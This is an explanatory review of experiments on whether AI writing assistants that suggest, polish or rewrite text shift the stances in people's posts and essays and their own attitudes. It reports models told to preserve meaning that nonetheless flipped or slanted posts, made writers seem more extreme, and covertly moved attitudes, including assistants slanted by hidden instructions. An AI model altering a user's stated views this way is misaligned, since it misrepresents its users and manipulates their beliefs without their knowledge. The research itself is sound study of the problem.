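# Do AI systems that reword what people say change what they believe?

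## How AI tools reword people, and what counts as a changed belief

A writing assistant is software that proposes, completes or edits text while a person is writing it. Ordinary email services have included them since 2018, and they have since spread to word processors and social networks. People also use chat assistants such as ChatGPT, which came out in 2022, to reword their thoughts. Much of this text is presumably routine, but some of it states an opinion, and the reworded version can state a slightly different one. Experiments can test whether that difference then changes what people think.

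A suggestion is text that an AI tool offers and the writer may accept or ignore. For example, a woman who means to post "Landlords in this city charge too much" might type "Landlords in this city" and pause. Her assistant then shows the continuation "provide homes for thousands of families" in grey, and she can add it to her post with one keystroke.

Now suppose she finishes the sentence herself and presses a button to polish it. She gets "Rising rents are putting real pressure on households across our city." This is a rewrite. It keeps most of her complaint but leaves out the landlords, so it no longer says who is charging the higher rents.

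Or she asks a chat assistant whether her sentence is fair, and the reply begins "Property owners in your city do charge more than most." The assistant has replaced her term with another for the same people, which is a vocabulary substitution. Her own text hasn't changed, but she has read her point with a different noun, which she may or may not use next time.

The three operations give her different chances to notice. She can compare a rewrite with the sentence she already wrote. She may see a suggestion before she has settled on a sentence, and the chat reply gives her nothing to accept or refuse.

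A rewrite can also make a writer sound surer without changing which side she takes. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) imagine a user who drafts "AI might be a useful tool for personalizing the education of students" and gets back a post that opens "Let's embrace the potential of AI". Both versions favour AI in schools, but the rewrite drops the "might". Researchers therefore measure stance by how strong an opinion is as well as which side it takes.

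### Where people meet these tools

Google announced Smart Compose, Gmail's autocomplete, on 8 May 2018 (Korosec, 2018, *Google's New 'Smart Compose' Feature Will Use AI to Write Emails*). It suggests the rest of a sentence as the user types, and the user can accept the suggestion by pressing Tab. Suggestions are on by default, according to Google's help page *Use Smart Compose in Gmail*.

Gmail's Help Me Write tool also drafts whole emails from a short instruction or polishes existing ones. Google's *Gmail is entering the Gemini era* announced in January 2026 that everyone could use it for free, starting in the United States. On 10 November 2026, Google (2026) began extending it to all adults with a work or school account. It is again on by default, but users and administrators can switch it off.

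The plainest example of an AI rewrite was a LinkedIn button that improved a member's post before publication. Entrepreneur reported that Ryan Roslansky, then LinkedIn's chief executive, said the tool was less popular than he had expected and that members risked a backlash if a post seemed AI-generated. On 30 July 2026 the company said it was removing the tool. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *LinkedIn adds a 'seems like AI slop' button*, describes the replacement as a proofreader that leaves the user's voice alone, and Engadget's *LinkedIn is testing a 'seems like AI slop' reporting tool* adds that LinkedIn was also removing AI rewriting from private messages. Findings about post improvement on LinkedIn therefore now concern a discontinued product, though anyone can still ask a chat assistant to improve a draft.

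Word processors were suggesting more inclusive vocabulary by 2020. Microsoft's *New AI tools help writers be more clear, concise and inclusive*, which announced the launch of its Editor that year, gives "firefighter" for "fireman" as a typical suggestion. Microsoft left these suggestions off by default. In March 2022, Google turned on word-choice and inclusive-language suggestions in Google Docs by default for many business and education customers (Google, 2022). The feature suggested "property owner" in place of "landlord", according to an article on Northeastern University's website. Google paused the rollout that May, citing performance.

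Microsoft's *Grammar settings* lists vocabulary and formality among the things Word's Editor can check, and Microsoft's *Check grammar, spelling, and more in Word* explains that Editor's underlines appear even when the user has closed its pane. But Microsoft ended support for Word's older whole-sentence rewrite suggestions after 1 October 2025 and pointed users to Copilot, its AI assistant, where they highlight a passage and ask for a new version (Microsoft, 2025).

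Company policy partly determines which words chat assistants use. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic's standing instructions to its assistant Claude call for neutral terminology and no unsolicited political opinions. That doesn't settle whether "landlord" or "property owner" is the neutral term. The choice depends on something else in the instructions or on the training, and the user sees only the resulting wording.

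### Expressed opinion, attitude and factual belief

An expressed opinion is the position a text conveys, whether or not its author agrees with it. An attitude is a person's own evaluation of an issue, which researchers usually measure with a survey question. A factual belief is a claim someone thinks is true, such as that rents in the city rose faster than wages last year, and it can be right or wrong.

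People use "believe" for both attitudes and factual beliefs, but one can change without the other. The woman with the post might come to blame landlords less for rents without changing what she believes about the rents themselves. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked people who had just written about social media whether it was good for society overall, which is a question about attitude. They also asked whether using it leads to mental health problems or addiction, which is much closer to a question of fact.

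A changed text is weak evidence that the writer's beliefs changed, because people accept new wording for other reasons too. It may have better grammar or sound like what an employer expects. The writer may be in a hurry, or may not have noticed that the meaning shifted. Jakesch and colleagues point out that paid participants in online studies can also finish sooner by accepting suggestions. To learn whether an attitude changed, a researcher has to ask the writer about it separately from the text. Tsirtsis and colleagues scored only texts, so their results are about expressed opinion, and they call for studies with human participants.

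Conversely, a writer may reject a suggestion but still spend a few seconds thinking about landlords as people who provide homes, and her post would not show it.

### The links between a reworded sentence and a changed view

For an assistant to shift opinion by rewording people, several things have to happen, and each can fail while the others hold.

1. **The tool alters the wording in a way that alters the opinion.** Researchers can test this without any users, by feeding a tool texts from both sides of an issue and scoring them before and after. What they look for is directional bias, the average movement towards one side. If a tool simply makes every text more emphatic, the movements on the two sides can cancel out, and the directional bias is then zero even though every text has changed.
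2. **The writer accepts the wording.** Fortune (2026) reported internal Google data in which 70% of enterprise users of Help Me Write in Docs or Gmail took its suggestion. That figure counts users. It doesn't reveal how often each of them accepted, how much they edited afterwards, or whether any opinion was at stake.
3. **The writer's attitude moves.** This takes a survey or some other measure separate from the text.
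4. **The change lasts.** A survey in the same sitting can't show this. Somebody has to go back to the same people days or weeks later.
5. **Readers are affected.** They may judge the issue differently, or misjudge what the author thinks.

A later link can hold without every earlier one. Readers see the post but not what its author thinks, so the fifth link can hold where the third fails. A thousand people could each publish a slightly softened complaint about landlords without changing their own views, and their neighbours could still get the impression that the city is fairly relaxed about rents. A chat reply skips the second link because the user has no edit to approve.

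### How an experiment isolates the effect

Comparing people who use writing assistants with people who don't would provide very little evidence about whether the tools change beliefs. The two groups probably differ in age, job and politics, and their attitudes may have differed before either group used the tool. Jakesch and colleagues found that participants accepted more suggestions when the suggestions matched their own views, so even among users, a correlation between accepting suggestions and agreeing with them could arise without anyone changing their mind.

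Random assignment deals with this by letting chance decide who gets the assistant, so that the groups are alike on average in everything else, including things nobody thought to measure. The people who write without the assistant are the control group, and their answers show roughly how the others would have answered without it. Jakesch and colleagues assigned 507 people to write unaided, 508 to write with an assistant that favoured social media and 491 to write with one that disparaged it. If using any assistant, whatever its slant, made people more cheerful about technology, researchers comparing assisted with unaided writers could mistake that effect for persuasion. Comparing the two assisted groups with each other largely avoids this problem.

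To say how large a difference is, researchers often use the effect size *d*, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which is a measure of how widely individual answers spread around the average. Suppose 400 people write about rents, half of them with an assistant that leans towards landlords, and everyone then rates their support for a rent cap from 1 to 7. The control group averages 4.0, the assisted group averages 3.7, and the standard deviation is 1.5:

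$$d = \frac{4.0 - 3.7}{1.5} = 0.2$$

An effect of 0.2 is small, meaning that the two groups' answers overlap almost entirely. If the answers follow a bell curve, a random person from the control group will support the cap more strongly than a random person from the other group about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. An effect this small is also hard to detect, because with 200 people in each group, chance alone will quite often produce a difference of 0.1 in either direction. This is why these experiments need hundreds of participants.

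The average also doesn't show whose beliefs changed. A drop of 0.3 points could mean that everybody softened a little, or that one person in ten dropped three points and the rest didn't change. Those would be very different findings about how persuasion works, but *d* is the same for both.

In the experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, the AI assistants shifted what people wrote by about *d* = 0.5 and their answers in the survey afterwards by about *d* = 0.2. The comparison is loose because the two numbers come from different scales, but anyone who had measured only the posts would probably have overestimated how far the writers' own attitudes had moved.

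### Tools built to push a view, and tools that lean without anyone intending it

Those assistants were slanted on purpose. Jakesch and colleagues used GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, and placed a hidden instruction before each participant's text telling the model to explain why social media is good, or bad, for society. In early trials this was too weak, because when a participant argued firmly for the other side, the model's continuations supported the participant's view. The researchers wanted to find out what a strong manipulation could do, so they inserted a second hidden instruction just before the participant's latest sentence. The result is good evidence about deliberately slanted tools but much weaker evidence about ordinary autocomplete, which may mostly suggest text that fits the user's own view.

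Ordinary tools do show bias, though. In 2018 a Google researcher typed "I am meeting an investor next week" and Smart Compose suggested "Do you want to meet him?", as TechRadar's *Google's made its AI less biased by banning gendered pronouns* describes. Google presumably didn't intend this bias, which the model had learned from text in which investors were usually men. The company responded by blocking gendered pronouns from the suggestions. Tsirtsis and colleagues found a similar bias with opinions. They instructed nine language models to preserve the voice and meaning of people's posts, but the edits still tended to favor one side, for instance by shifting posts towards gun control and against atheism.

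The social network X has a feature called "Explain this post", in which the AI model Grok adds context to users' posts. Tsirtsis and colleagues ran X's published instructions on 78 posts about abortion, half from each side, and found that Grok's context supported the pro-life posts more often than the pro-choice ones. They then removed the instructions' four guidelines one at a time. Without the guideline that asks for "truthful and based insights" and for challenges to mainstream narratives, the lean was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. The test therefore identified which guideline to change. Someone wrote that guideline deliberately, but it doesn't mention abortion, and the outputs can't show whether its author foresaw the effect.

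## What AI rewriting does to meaning, and whether writers accept it

Tsirtsis and colleagues tested nine language models and found that they shifted the opinions in people's posts despite instructions to preserve their meaning. The models polished tweets or turned single sentences from websites into posts, on 13 contested topics such as abortion, nuclear energy and school uniforms. Earlier researchers had labelled each tweet and sentence as for or against its topic. Eight of the models are open-weight, which means anyone can download and run them, and the ninth is the proprietary GPT-5.6 Luna. The models' standing instructions were to write clear, concise posts "while keeping the user's voice and meaning", and the requests were ordinary ones, such as "Improve the following post".

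To score stance, the researchers used software that turns a text into an embedding, a long list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar content get similar lists. A post scores close to 1 if its embedding resembles those of human texts in favour, and close to 0 if it resembles those of texts against. Bias is the score after editing, *y*, minus the score before, *x*:

$$\beta = y - x$$

For example, someone tweeted sarcastically that wanting a better world for everyone apparently made them ugly, with the hashtag #feminist. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, rewrote this to declare that speaking up for equality made the writer "unapologetically beautiful". The score rose from 0.70 to 0.97, a bias of about 0.26 when calculated from the unrounded scores. The researchers averaged this number over a set of posts balanced between both sides to get the directional bias.

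On average, Google's Gemma 3 12B made tweets more favourable to feminism, abortion, acknowledging climate change, Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, and less favourable to atheism. The other models showed broadly the same pattern, except for a few combinations of model and topic where the bias was too small to distinguish from chance.

Those averages exclude every post that changed sides, because the researchers assumed that users would be unlikely to share a post that contradicted them. Changing sides was common, though, and on topics with a clear bias, posts mostly moved in the direction of that bias. The table gives the percentage of posts that changed sides. In the rows on gun control and the death penalty, the AI drafted posts from single sentences. In the rest, it polished tweets.

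| Topic | Gemma 3 12B: against → for | Gemma 3 12B: for → against | GPT-5.6 Luna: against → for | GPT-5.6 Luna: for → against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminism | 61% | <1% | 19% | 1% |
| Gun control | 32% | <1% | 21% | 1% |
| Abortion | 17% | 2% | 6% | 1% |
| Hillary Clinton | 12% | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| Donald Trump | 8% | 8% | 4% | 3% |
| Atheism | 1% | 19% | 4% | 2% |
| Death penalty | <1% | 22% | 2% | 11% |

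GPT-5.6 Luna changed fewer posts than Gemma, but it still turned about a fifth of the arguments against gun control into arguments for it, and almost never did the reverse.

Some rewrites clearly switched sides. Llama 3.1 8B turned a tweet tagged #AbortionIsMurder into one tagged #ProChoice. Other apparent switches may be scoring errors. The scoring software agreed with the human labels on 87% of the tweets overall and 82% of those about feminism. It also learned from raw tweets, where opposition to feminism probably tends to come with a hostile tone, so a model that only removed the insults could raise the score without changing the writer's position. As a check, Tsirtsis and colleagues added political viewpoints to one model's instructions. Its bias in favour of abortion weakened and eventually reversed as the viewpoints became more conservative, so the scores do respond to content. The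 direction of the shifts is therefore more reliable than the exact percentages.

The researchers also had the models write their own statements about each topic. Models that expressed a more favourable opinion tended to push edits further in that direction (*r* = .41), but stated opinions account for only roughly a sixth of the variation in bias (*r*² ≈ .17). A model's stated opinion on gun control is therefore a poor predictor of how it will edit a post about gun control. Atheism is the clearest exception to the overall pattern, because the models wrote favourably about it but their edits tended to move posts against it.

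One possible explanation is that the edits make posts more cheerful. Several of the published tweets labelled as against atheism simply express faith, which a more cheerful tone strengthens. The same tone weakens the atheist tweets, which often attack religion. For example, when one sceptic asked how the crucifixion could have led to salvation, Ministral 3 8B's rewrite included the hashtag #HistoricalGrace. Cheerfulness would also help both Clinton and Trump, but it doesn't obviously explain the result for gun control.

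### Essays revised by students and by AI

Editing an essay is a stricter test of whether AI rewriting changes meaning than making a tweet more engaging. A tweet contains so little that the model almost has to add something, whereas an essay already contains its argument.

In 2021, before ChatGPT was released, 86 university students wrote essays for or against self-driving cars, then revised them using feedback from a human expert. For *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), Abdulhai, White and colleagues gave the same drafts and feedback to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku. The students' small changes had moved their essays' embeddings in various directions, but the models made much larger changes, mostly in one direction, and produced essays unlike any the students had written. When asked for general revisions, the models cut pronouns by 40–60%, whereas the students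 typically changed the frequency of any part of speech by less than 5%.

A shift in an embedding can reflect style as well as content, so individual edits are needed to show whether the meaning changed. One student had concluded that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars, because the perks did not outweigh the cons. Claude Haiku, revising for grammar, dropped the "perhaps" and reversed the reason, writing that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" while still concluding that America wasn't ready. Another student had given the arguments on both sides before concluding in favour. GPT-5 mini opened with the conclusion and reduced the objections to a remark that the technology is imperfect. Abdulhai and colleagues report that the edits moved essays towards support for self-driving cars, but they illustrate this with examples and don't count how many of the 86 essays changed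 position.

Their most quoted finding, that meaning shifts even when the model is only supposed to fix grammar, is true, but the size of the shift depends heavily on the conditions. The request "Revise this essay for grammar" came with the expert's feedback, which also covered claims, evidence and reasoning, so a human editor might have been unsure what to fix too. Without the feedback, the shift fell from 0.042 to 0.013 for GPT-5 mini and from 0.033 to 0.012 for Gemini (these are distances between embeddings, useful only for comparison with each other). The prompt for the "minimal" condition asked the model to rewrite the essay at a similar length, which is more than a minimal edit. On a second embedding, again without feedback, GPT-5 mini's shift was 0.240 for that rewrite and 0.051 for grammar. Somebody who asks only for grammar corrections should therefore expect far less change than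 somebody who asks for a rewrite, though a single swapped clause can still alter the argument.

The choice of measure also matters. In *CLEAR*, Huber and Niklaus (2025) had older open-weight models improve arguments, including drafts from the same set of student essays. Language models rated the new versions as more persuasive and more coherent. The tone of the English texts became more negative, whereas Abdulhai and colleagues found increases in both positive words (37–54%) and negative words (24–38%). Huber and Niklaus scored overall tone, while Abdulhai and colleagues counted positive and negative words separately, and the models and prompts also differed. Neither study alone is enough to conclude that AI editing makes arguments more positive.

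### Similar content in a more uniform style

Other researchers have concluded that rewriting mostly preserves meaning. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) had three models polish several thousand texts, including Reddit posts and scientific papers from before ChatGPT. They compared the embeddings of each text before and after polishing on a similarity scale where 1 means identical, and 87% of the pairs scored above 0.95. In *Voice Under Revision*, Van Nuenen (2026) did the same with 300 personal stories and newer models, and got averages between 0.84 and 0.90.

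So the same kind of measurement has led to opposite conclusions. The findings are compatible, because each text can stay close to its original while all of them shift slightly in the same direction. Embeddings also reflect a passage's topic much more readily than its stance. "Rent caps work" and "Rent caps don't work" share nearly all their words, and many embeddings will place them close together. High similarity is therefore better evidence that a rewrite kept the topic than that it kept the stance.

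People can find it hard to agree on whether a rewrite has changed a claim's meaning. In *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026), annotators checked claims polished by a model that had been told to preserve their meaning. They agreed that the meaning rarely changed, but disagreed about which claims had changed. If careful annotators can't agree, a writer glancing over her own reworded post will probably miss some changes too.

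The evidence that rewriting makes style more uniform is much clearer. Sourati and colleagues found that it reduced the variation in writing complexity between texts by 21–50%. Van Nuenen tracked 13 features of style, such as word length and the use of "I", and found that GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all shifted each feature in the same direction. Asking the models to preserve the author's voice reduced the changes by only 32% on average. The rewritten stories also contained more abstract nouns and fewer words such as "because". That is mostly a matter of taste in a story, but in an argument, words such as "because" introduce the reasons.

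Style can also carry political signals. Sourati and colleagues trained software to guess writers' party from their text. After AI rewrote the text, the software labelled more of the writers as Democrats, including some who were Republicans. Readers who rely on the same cues could also get a writer's party wrong, though the result isn't evidence that anyone's stated position changed.

### More extreme and more confident

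*How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) relies on human readers' judgements. In the main study, which ran in June and July 2025, 1,501 British adults each responded to three political propositions from a pool of 100, half in line with left-wing views and half with right-wing ones. For each proposition, they gave a rating from 0 to 100, listed at least two reasons and wrote a paragraph. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote another paragraph using only the rating, only the reasons or only the participant's paragraph. Participants could edit the AI's paragraph until it reflected their opinion, and then said which version they preferred for explaining their view to someone.

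A separate group of 10,017 readers rated the paragraphs on 29 dimensions without knowing that AI was involved. The main comparison excludes the 16% of cases where writers preferred their own paragraph, so it describes text that people might have used. On scales from 0 to 100, the same writers seemed 4.5 points more extreme in their political opinions and 7.8 points more confident with AI than without it. They also seemed more optimistic (+9.6) and less angry (−3.7). The largest change on these scales was in how informative the writing seemed (+23.4).

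Much of the extra confidence went to people who had sounded unsure. Writers whose own paragraphs ranked near the bottom for confidence gained 18.3 points, while those near the top gained 2.6. This might count as a correction if a writer had expressed herself badly, but if she was unsure about immigration policy and said so, it removes part of her opinion.

The changes were much smaller when the writer supplied a full paragraph. Across the 20 dimensions, each rated from 0 to 100, the average change was 10.5 points when the model had only the rating and 10.2 when it had the list of reasons, compared with 6.0 when it improved a full paragraph and 4.8 when it rewrote one. The push towards extremity was strongest when the model worked from the list of reasons, so the overall figure of 4.5 is probably too high for somebody polishing a finished draft.

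The three models changed readers' impressions by almost the same amount, averaging 8.8, 8.7 and 8.6 points, so switching between them would not have helped a writer much.

### Why one study found neutrality and another found extremity

Abdulhai and colleagues also ran an experiment with live writers, and its main result seems to contradict that of Röttger and colleagues. They asked 100 Americans to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 45 to write without AI and gave the other 55 access to GPT-4o mini, to use however they liked. Among the heavy users, the proportion of neutral essays was 68.9% higher than in the group without AI. This is a relative increase, so if 30 in 100 unaided essays had been neutral, about 51 in 100 of the heavy users' essays would have been.

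The heavy users selected themselves, however. Of the 55 people with access, 28 had the AI write little or none of their text, including 12 who refused to use it for writing the essay at all. The result comes from comparing the remaining 27 with the 45 who had no access. Random assignment makes the full group of 55 comparable with the 45, but it doesn't do the same for the 27 who chose to hand over most of the work. Someone with no firm view about money and happiness may be more inclined to let an AI write the essay, and would have written a neutral one anyway. The questionnaires covered AI and writing, not money, so nobody can check what the heavy users thought beforehand.

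The same problem affects a finding from outside the laboratory. Detection software classified 21% of the peer reviews for ICLR 2026, a leading machine learning conference, as AI-generated. Abdulhai and colleagues compared scores for about 9,000 papers that had one review of each kind. The AI reviews averaged 4.43 and the human ones 4.13. Differences in quality between papers can't explain the gap, because both sets of reviews covered the same papers. But reviewers who delegate the job to AI may be more lenient, or more rushed, than those who don't.

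Even if the AI did make the essays more neutral, this could still fit with the findings from Britain, because the models started with different information. A user can ask for an essay about money and happiness without saying what she thinks, and a model that hasn't been told her view may well present both sides. Röttger and colleagues always gave the model at least the writer's rating of the proposition. When the rating showed that she disagreed, the model argued against the proposition more forcefully than she had. If this explanation is right, AI text tends to be more neutral when the user hasn't stated a position and more extreme when she has. Neither study tested this, but researchers could do so by giving the same writers the same topics and, in one condition, telling the model only the topic.

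The measures differ too. Abdulhai and colleagues had GPT-4o sort essays into for, against and neutral, while Röttger and colleagues averaged readers' ratings of how extreme the writer seemed. A tool could produce more neutral essays and also make the rest more extreme. The first study would then detect only the increase in neutral essays, and the second only the increase in extremity.

The directional bias that Tsirtsis and colleagues measured differs from a general strengthening, but the two can occur together. For example, a post against a rent cap might score 0.30 and a post in favour 0.70. If a tool pushes both outwards by 0.05 and also moves both towards the rent cap by 0.05, the opponent's post stays at 0.30 and the supporter's rises to 0.80. The directional bias is 0.05, the average of 0 and 0.10. The opponent has no reason to complain about her own post, and the supporter may be pleased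 with his, but the two posts together now favour the rent cap.

### Whether writers accept the new wording

The writers in the study by Röttger and colleagues edited the AI paragraph only 23% of the time, and most of their edits were minor. They preferred the AI paragraph to their own in 63% of cases, preferred their own in 16%, and had no preference in the rest. These figures are more informative here than Google's count of users who accepted a Help Me Write suggestion, because every text in the study stated a political opinion and every writer could compare the AI version with their own.

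The writers may have preferred the AI's paragraph because it expressed what they meant better than their own did. They had already written their own, so choosing the AI's saved them no work. In 52% of the cases where they preferred the AI's paragraph, or about a third of all cases, they said it reflected their opinion better. Many people know what they think about a policy but struggle to put it into a hundred words. The heavy users in the American experiment were also as satisfied with their essays as the people who wrote unaided, even though they felt the essays were much less in their own voice.

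Alternatively, the writers may have overlooked what had changed. Editing takes more effort than choosing, and paid participants may have avoided it. On average, they opposed AI making their political stance seem more extreme, scoring its acceptability at 35 out of 100, yet they approved paragraphs that did this. A majority also preferred the AI's paragraph when the model had seen only their rating. In those cases the model had supplied all the reasons, so the writers were endorsing an argument they hadn't given it.

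Röttger and colleagues found that AI assistance made readers' impressions of writers less accurate, judged by what the writers had reported about themselves. This counts against the explanation that the AI mainly helped people say what they meant, since readers should then have understood them better. Still, a paragraph can explain a writer's reasons well but misrepresent how sure she is of them, and a writer who checks only the reasons won't notice.

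Ignorance doesn't seem to fully explain why writers accept these changes either. In a follow-up study, general warnings that AI can distort opinions had no reliable effect on what writers edited or preferred. Some writers may notice that a paragraph is a bit strong but accept it because it is clear. They might also be more careful with an email to their boss or a post under their own name than with a paragraph for strangers in a study.

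Reading the AI's paragraph may also change what a writer believes. If it makes a confident, well-organised case for her side, she may come to hold her view a little more strongly, so that the paragraph does reflect her opinion by the time someone asks her. Röttger and colleagues recorded each writer's agreement with the proposition before the AI produced its paragraph, so that rating can't show whether her view changed afterwards.

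## Experiments on AI suggestions and writers' attitudes

Jakesch and colleagues seem to have been the first to test whether a language model whose suggestions favor one side of a public issue changes the attitudes of people who write with it. Participants saw a mock Reddit discussion of whether social media is good for society and wrote at least five sentences in reply. In the two groups with an assistant, a suggestion began to appear about a second and a half after the writer paused, and it continued letter by letter to at least two sentences unless the writer resumed typing. Writers could accept it one word at a time with the Tab key or request another.

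Five hundred other people then judged the posts sentence by sentence. The odds that a sentence praised social media were 2.04 times as high with the favourable assistant as without one (95% confidence interval 1.83 to 2.30). The odds that a sentence criticised it were 2.0 times as high with the critical assistant (1.79 to 2.24). Chance is very unlikely to explain either result.

On average, participants wrote 63% of their sentences without any help, and only 11.5% of sentences came entirely from the model. But one in ten participants took more than three quarters of their post from it. Posts by people who finished in under 160 seconds differed from unaided posts about twice as much as posts by those who took four to six minutes (0.38 against 0.20, on a scale from −1 to 1). Convenience therefore explains part of the effect on the text, but posts by people who took their time still differed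 noticeably from unaided ones.

In the survey afterwards, 45% of the people who had used the favourable assistant said that social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written without an assistant (*d* = 0.22). The critical assistant moved answers the other way by *d* = 0.19. The two assisted groups ended up roughly 0.4 apart, a gap that must come from the assistants' slant.

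Few participants noticed that slant. Among people who shared the assistant's view, 10% disagreed that its suggestions were "balanced and reasonable". Among people who held the opposing view, 30% disagreed and more than half agreed. The question may understate how many noticed the slant, because an argument can be one-sided and still seem reasonable. But only 34% of the people who shared the assistant's view, and about 20% of those who didn't, thought it had inspired or changed their argument.

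These percentages depend on knowing which side each participant was on before the task. The researchers didn't ask beforehand, because people who have just stated a position may feel bound to stick to it. They asked at the end what participants had thought before the task, and those recollections also leaned towards the assistant's side, by 0.14 standard deviations. Some people may have changed their minds and then remembered their new view as the one they had always held, so they had no reason to report any influence.

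### Standardised tests, the death penalty and three other topics

Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2026), in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, tested five more topics in two experiments with 2,582 people. They preregistered both, recording their plans before collecting the data. Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, describes the first, in which 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised testing. One group wrote unaided. Another received suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had set to favour testing. A third wrote without the assistant after reading a list of the AI's arguments.

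Everyone then answered a survey in which unrelated questions disguised the purpose of the study. On a five-point scale, the attitudes of people who had used the assistant were nearly half a point closer to its position than those of people who had written unaided. If the standard deviation were 1.2, this would be an effect of slightly under 0.4 standard deviations, almost twice what Jakesch and colleagues found. The two studies used different topics, models and essay tasks, so it is hard to say why the effect would be larger.

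The assistant also had a stronger effect than the list. Participants were randomly assigned to one or the other, so the format clearly made a difference. Williams-Ceci and colleagues conclude that the assistant influences people partly by leading them to include the biased arguments in their own writing. That may well be right, but the formats also differed in other ways. People could skim the list, and they saw it only once, before they started writing. The assistant kept suggesting arguments while they wrote, each as a continuation of their own sentence. Any of these differences could have made the assistant more persuasive, even if nobody had accepted its suggestions.

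In the second experiment, 1,097 people wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking, this time with suggestions from GPT-4. The researchers gave the assistant a liberal slant on some topics and a conservative one on others. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* gives an example in which a participant typed "In my view," and the assistant continued with the claim that the death penalty should be illegal because the US Constitution prohibits cruel and unusual punishment.

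The researchers had asked participants for their attitudes weeks earlier, which fixed the main weakness of the 2023 design. They could see how far each person's attitude had shifted, and few participants would have remembered their first answer well enough to repeat it. People who used the assistant shifted towards the position it favoured, while the control group didn't shift. The slant varied by topic, so a general shift among AI users, such as becoming more liberal, can't explain the result.

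Jakesch and colleagues had chosen social media as a topic partly because people were less likely to have entrenched views on it. Most Americans have presumably heard arguments about the death penalty for years, so the second experiment is some evidence that AI suggestions can also shift attitudes on more familiar disputes. Its result is an average over four topics, though, and the effect may have been larger for fracking than for the death penalty.

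### Whether reading a suggestion is enough

About 30% of the assisted writers in the first of these experiments accepted no suggestions. Scientific American reported that attitudes shifted even among people who hadn't used any of the AI's text. If so, refusing suggestions may give little protection against the shift. The evidence for this is weaker than for the overall effect.

Williams-Ceci told Dolan that attitudes shifted "even including participants who did not actually accept the suggestions". But the average attitude can shift even if none of these participants changed theirs. If 70% of the writers moved by 0.65 points and the other 30% did not move, the average shift would be 0.455, still nearly half a point.

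The people who accepted no suggestions therefore need a separate analysis. But they selected themselves, like the heavy AI users in the experiment by Abdulhai and colleagues, so the control group has no matching subgroup to compare them with.

The resulting error could go in either direction. In the 2023 experiment, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer suggestions. If the same happened here, the people who refused every suggestion were less keen on standardised tests to begin with, and it would be quite striking if they ended up more favourable than the control group. But good writers may also refuse suggestions because they don't need them, and they may approve of tests because they have often done well in them. They would then look persuaded when they had been in favour from the start.

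The second experiment measured each person's attitude weeks earlier, which only partly solves this problem. People who give an extreme answer once tend to give a milder one the next time, whatever happens in between. If the people who refused everything were mostly strong opponents of the assistant's position, this tendency alone would move their answers closer to it.

Some other evidence suggests that writers absorb suggestions they don't accept. *Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) analysed the keystroke records of 1,291 participants from the 2023 experiment. Assisted writers spent about 250 seconds on their posts and had a suggestion on the screen for about 110 of those seconds. The control group's pauses would have triggered only 72 seconds of suggestions, so the assisted writers apparently spent around 40 extra seconds reading and weighing the suggestions.

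Writers who saw at least one suggestion on a topic, such as addiction or loneliness, also had 1.65 times the odds of typing something about it themselves, compared with writers who saw none. This is some evidence that the suggestions influenced what people wrote, but the model continued whatever the writer had already typed, so somebody who began with addiction would have received more suggestions about addiction. The figure also includes people who accepted a sentence about loneliness and then added a story of their own. Bhat and colleagues say their work is not strictly causal.

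They also interviewed 19 people right after a similar task, while replaying each person's session. One had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong". Another denied that the AI had influenced the writing, "because in the end I chose not to use some of its suggestions". Two argued against suggestions they disagreed with. In those cases the assistant influenced what the post was about but may have left the writer's attitude unchanged or even hardened it.

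A better test would show everyone the same kind of suggestions and disable the Tab key for a random half. If both halves' attitudes shifted equally, reading the suggestions would be enough to cause the shift.

### Warnings that didn't help

The second experiment by Williams-Ceci and colleagues also tested whether people resist the influence once they know about the bias. The researchers warned some participants about the assistant's bias before the task and told others immediately after it. Neither approach measurably reduced the shift in participants' attitudes. Williams-Ceci said the result surprised the team because similar warnings have helped people resist misinformation. The team had also expected awareness to matter because few participants in the first experiment recognised the bias. According to Science News, roughly three-quarters of the people who received suggestions called them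 reasonable and balanced.

The experiment could have missed a modest benefit from warnings. Its 1,097 participants were split among four groups, or about 270 people each if the groups were equal. One group wrote unaided, one got AI suggestions without a warning, and two got suggestions with a warning. The experiment would probably have detected the benefit if a warning had protected most people.

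Warnings do seem to work in some other settings. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants sorted tissue samples into healthy and diseased with the help of a flawed AI, and they picked up less of its bias when a message warned them about its errors. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT argued against people's misconceptions about economics and was less persuasive when they thought it was politically biased.

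The difference may arise because a warning helps more when people have something to check or somebody to distrust. A participant can look at a tissue sample again, and she can easily treat a chatbot that openly disagrees with her as an opponent. But she can't check a suggestion about fracking against a correct answer, and the suggestion completes a sentence she started herself. She may remember the warning and still find the sentence sensible. No experiment has compared these situations directly, so this explanation is only a guess.

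### How far the results apply to everyday tools

Participants sometimes give the answers they think researchers want, which psychologists call a demand effect. This probably explains little of the shift in opinions. When Jakesch and colleagues asked people what the study was about, only about 14% mentioned the assistant's possible effect on opinions. The warnings in the later study nearly revealed its purpose, so participants who wanted to seem independent could have corrected their answers, but the shift stayed about the same.

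A wish to be consistent is harder to rule out. Somebody who has just written five sentences praising social media may feel slightly foolish saying in a survey that it is bad for society. Her answer would then reflect what she had just written and might be different the next morning. Asking unrelated questions between the writing task and the survey helps hide the study's purpose, but it doesn't make her forget what she wrote.

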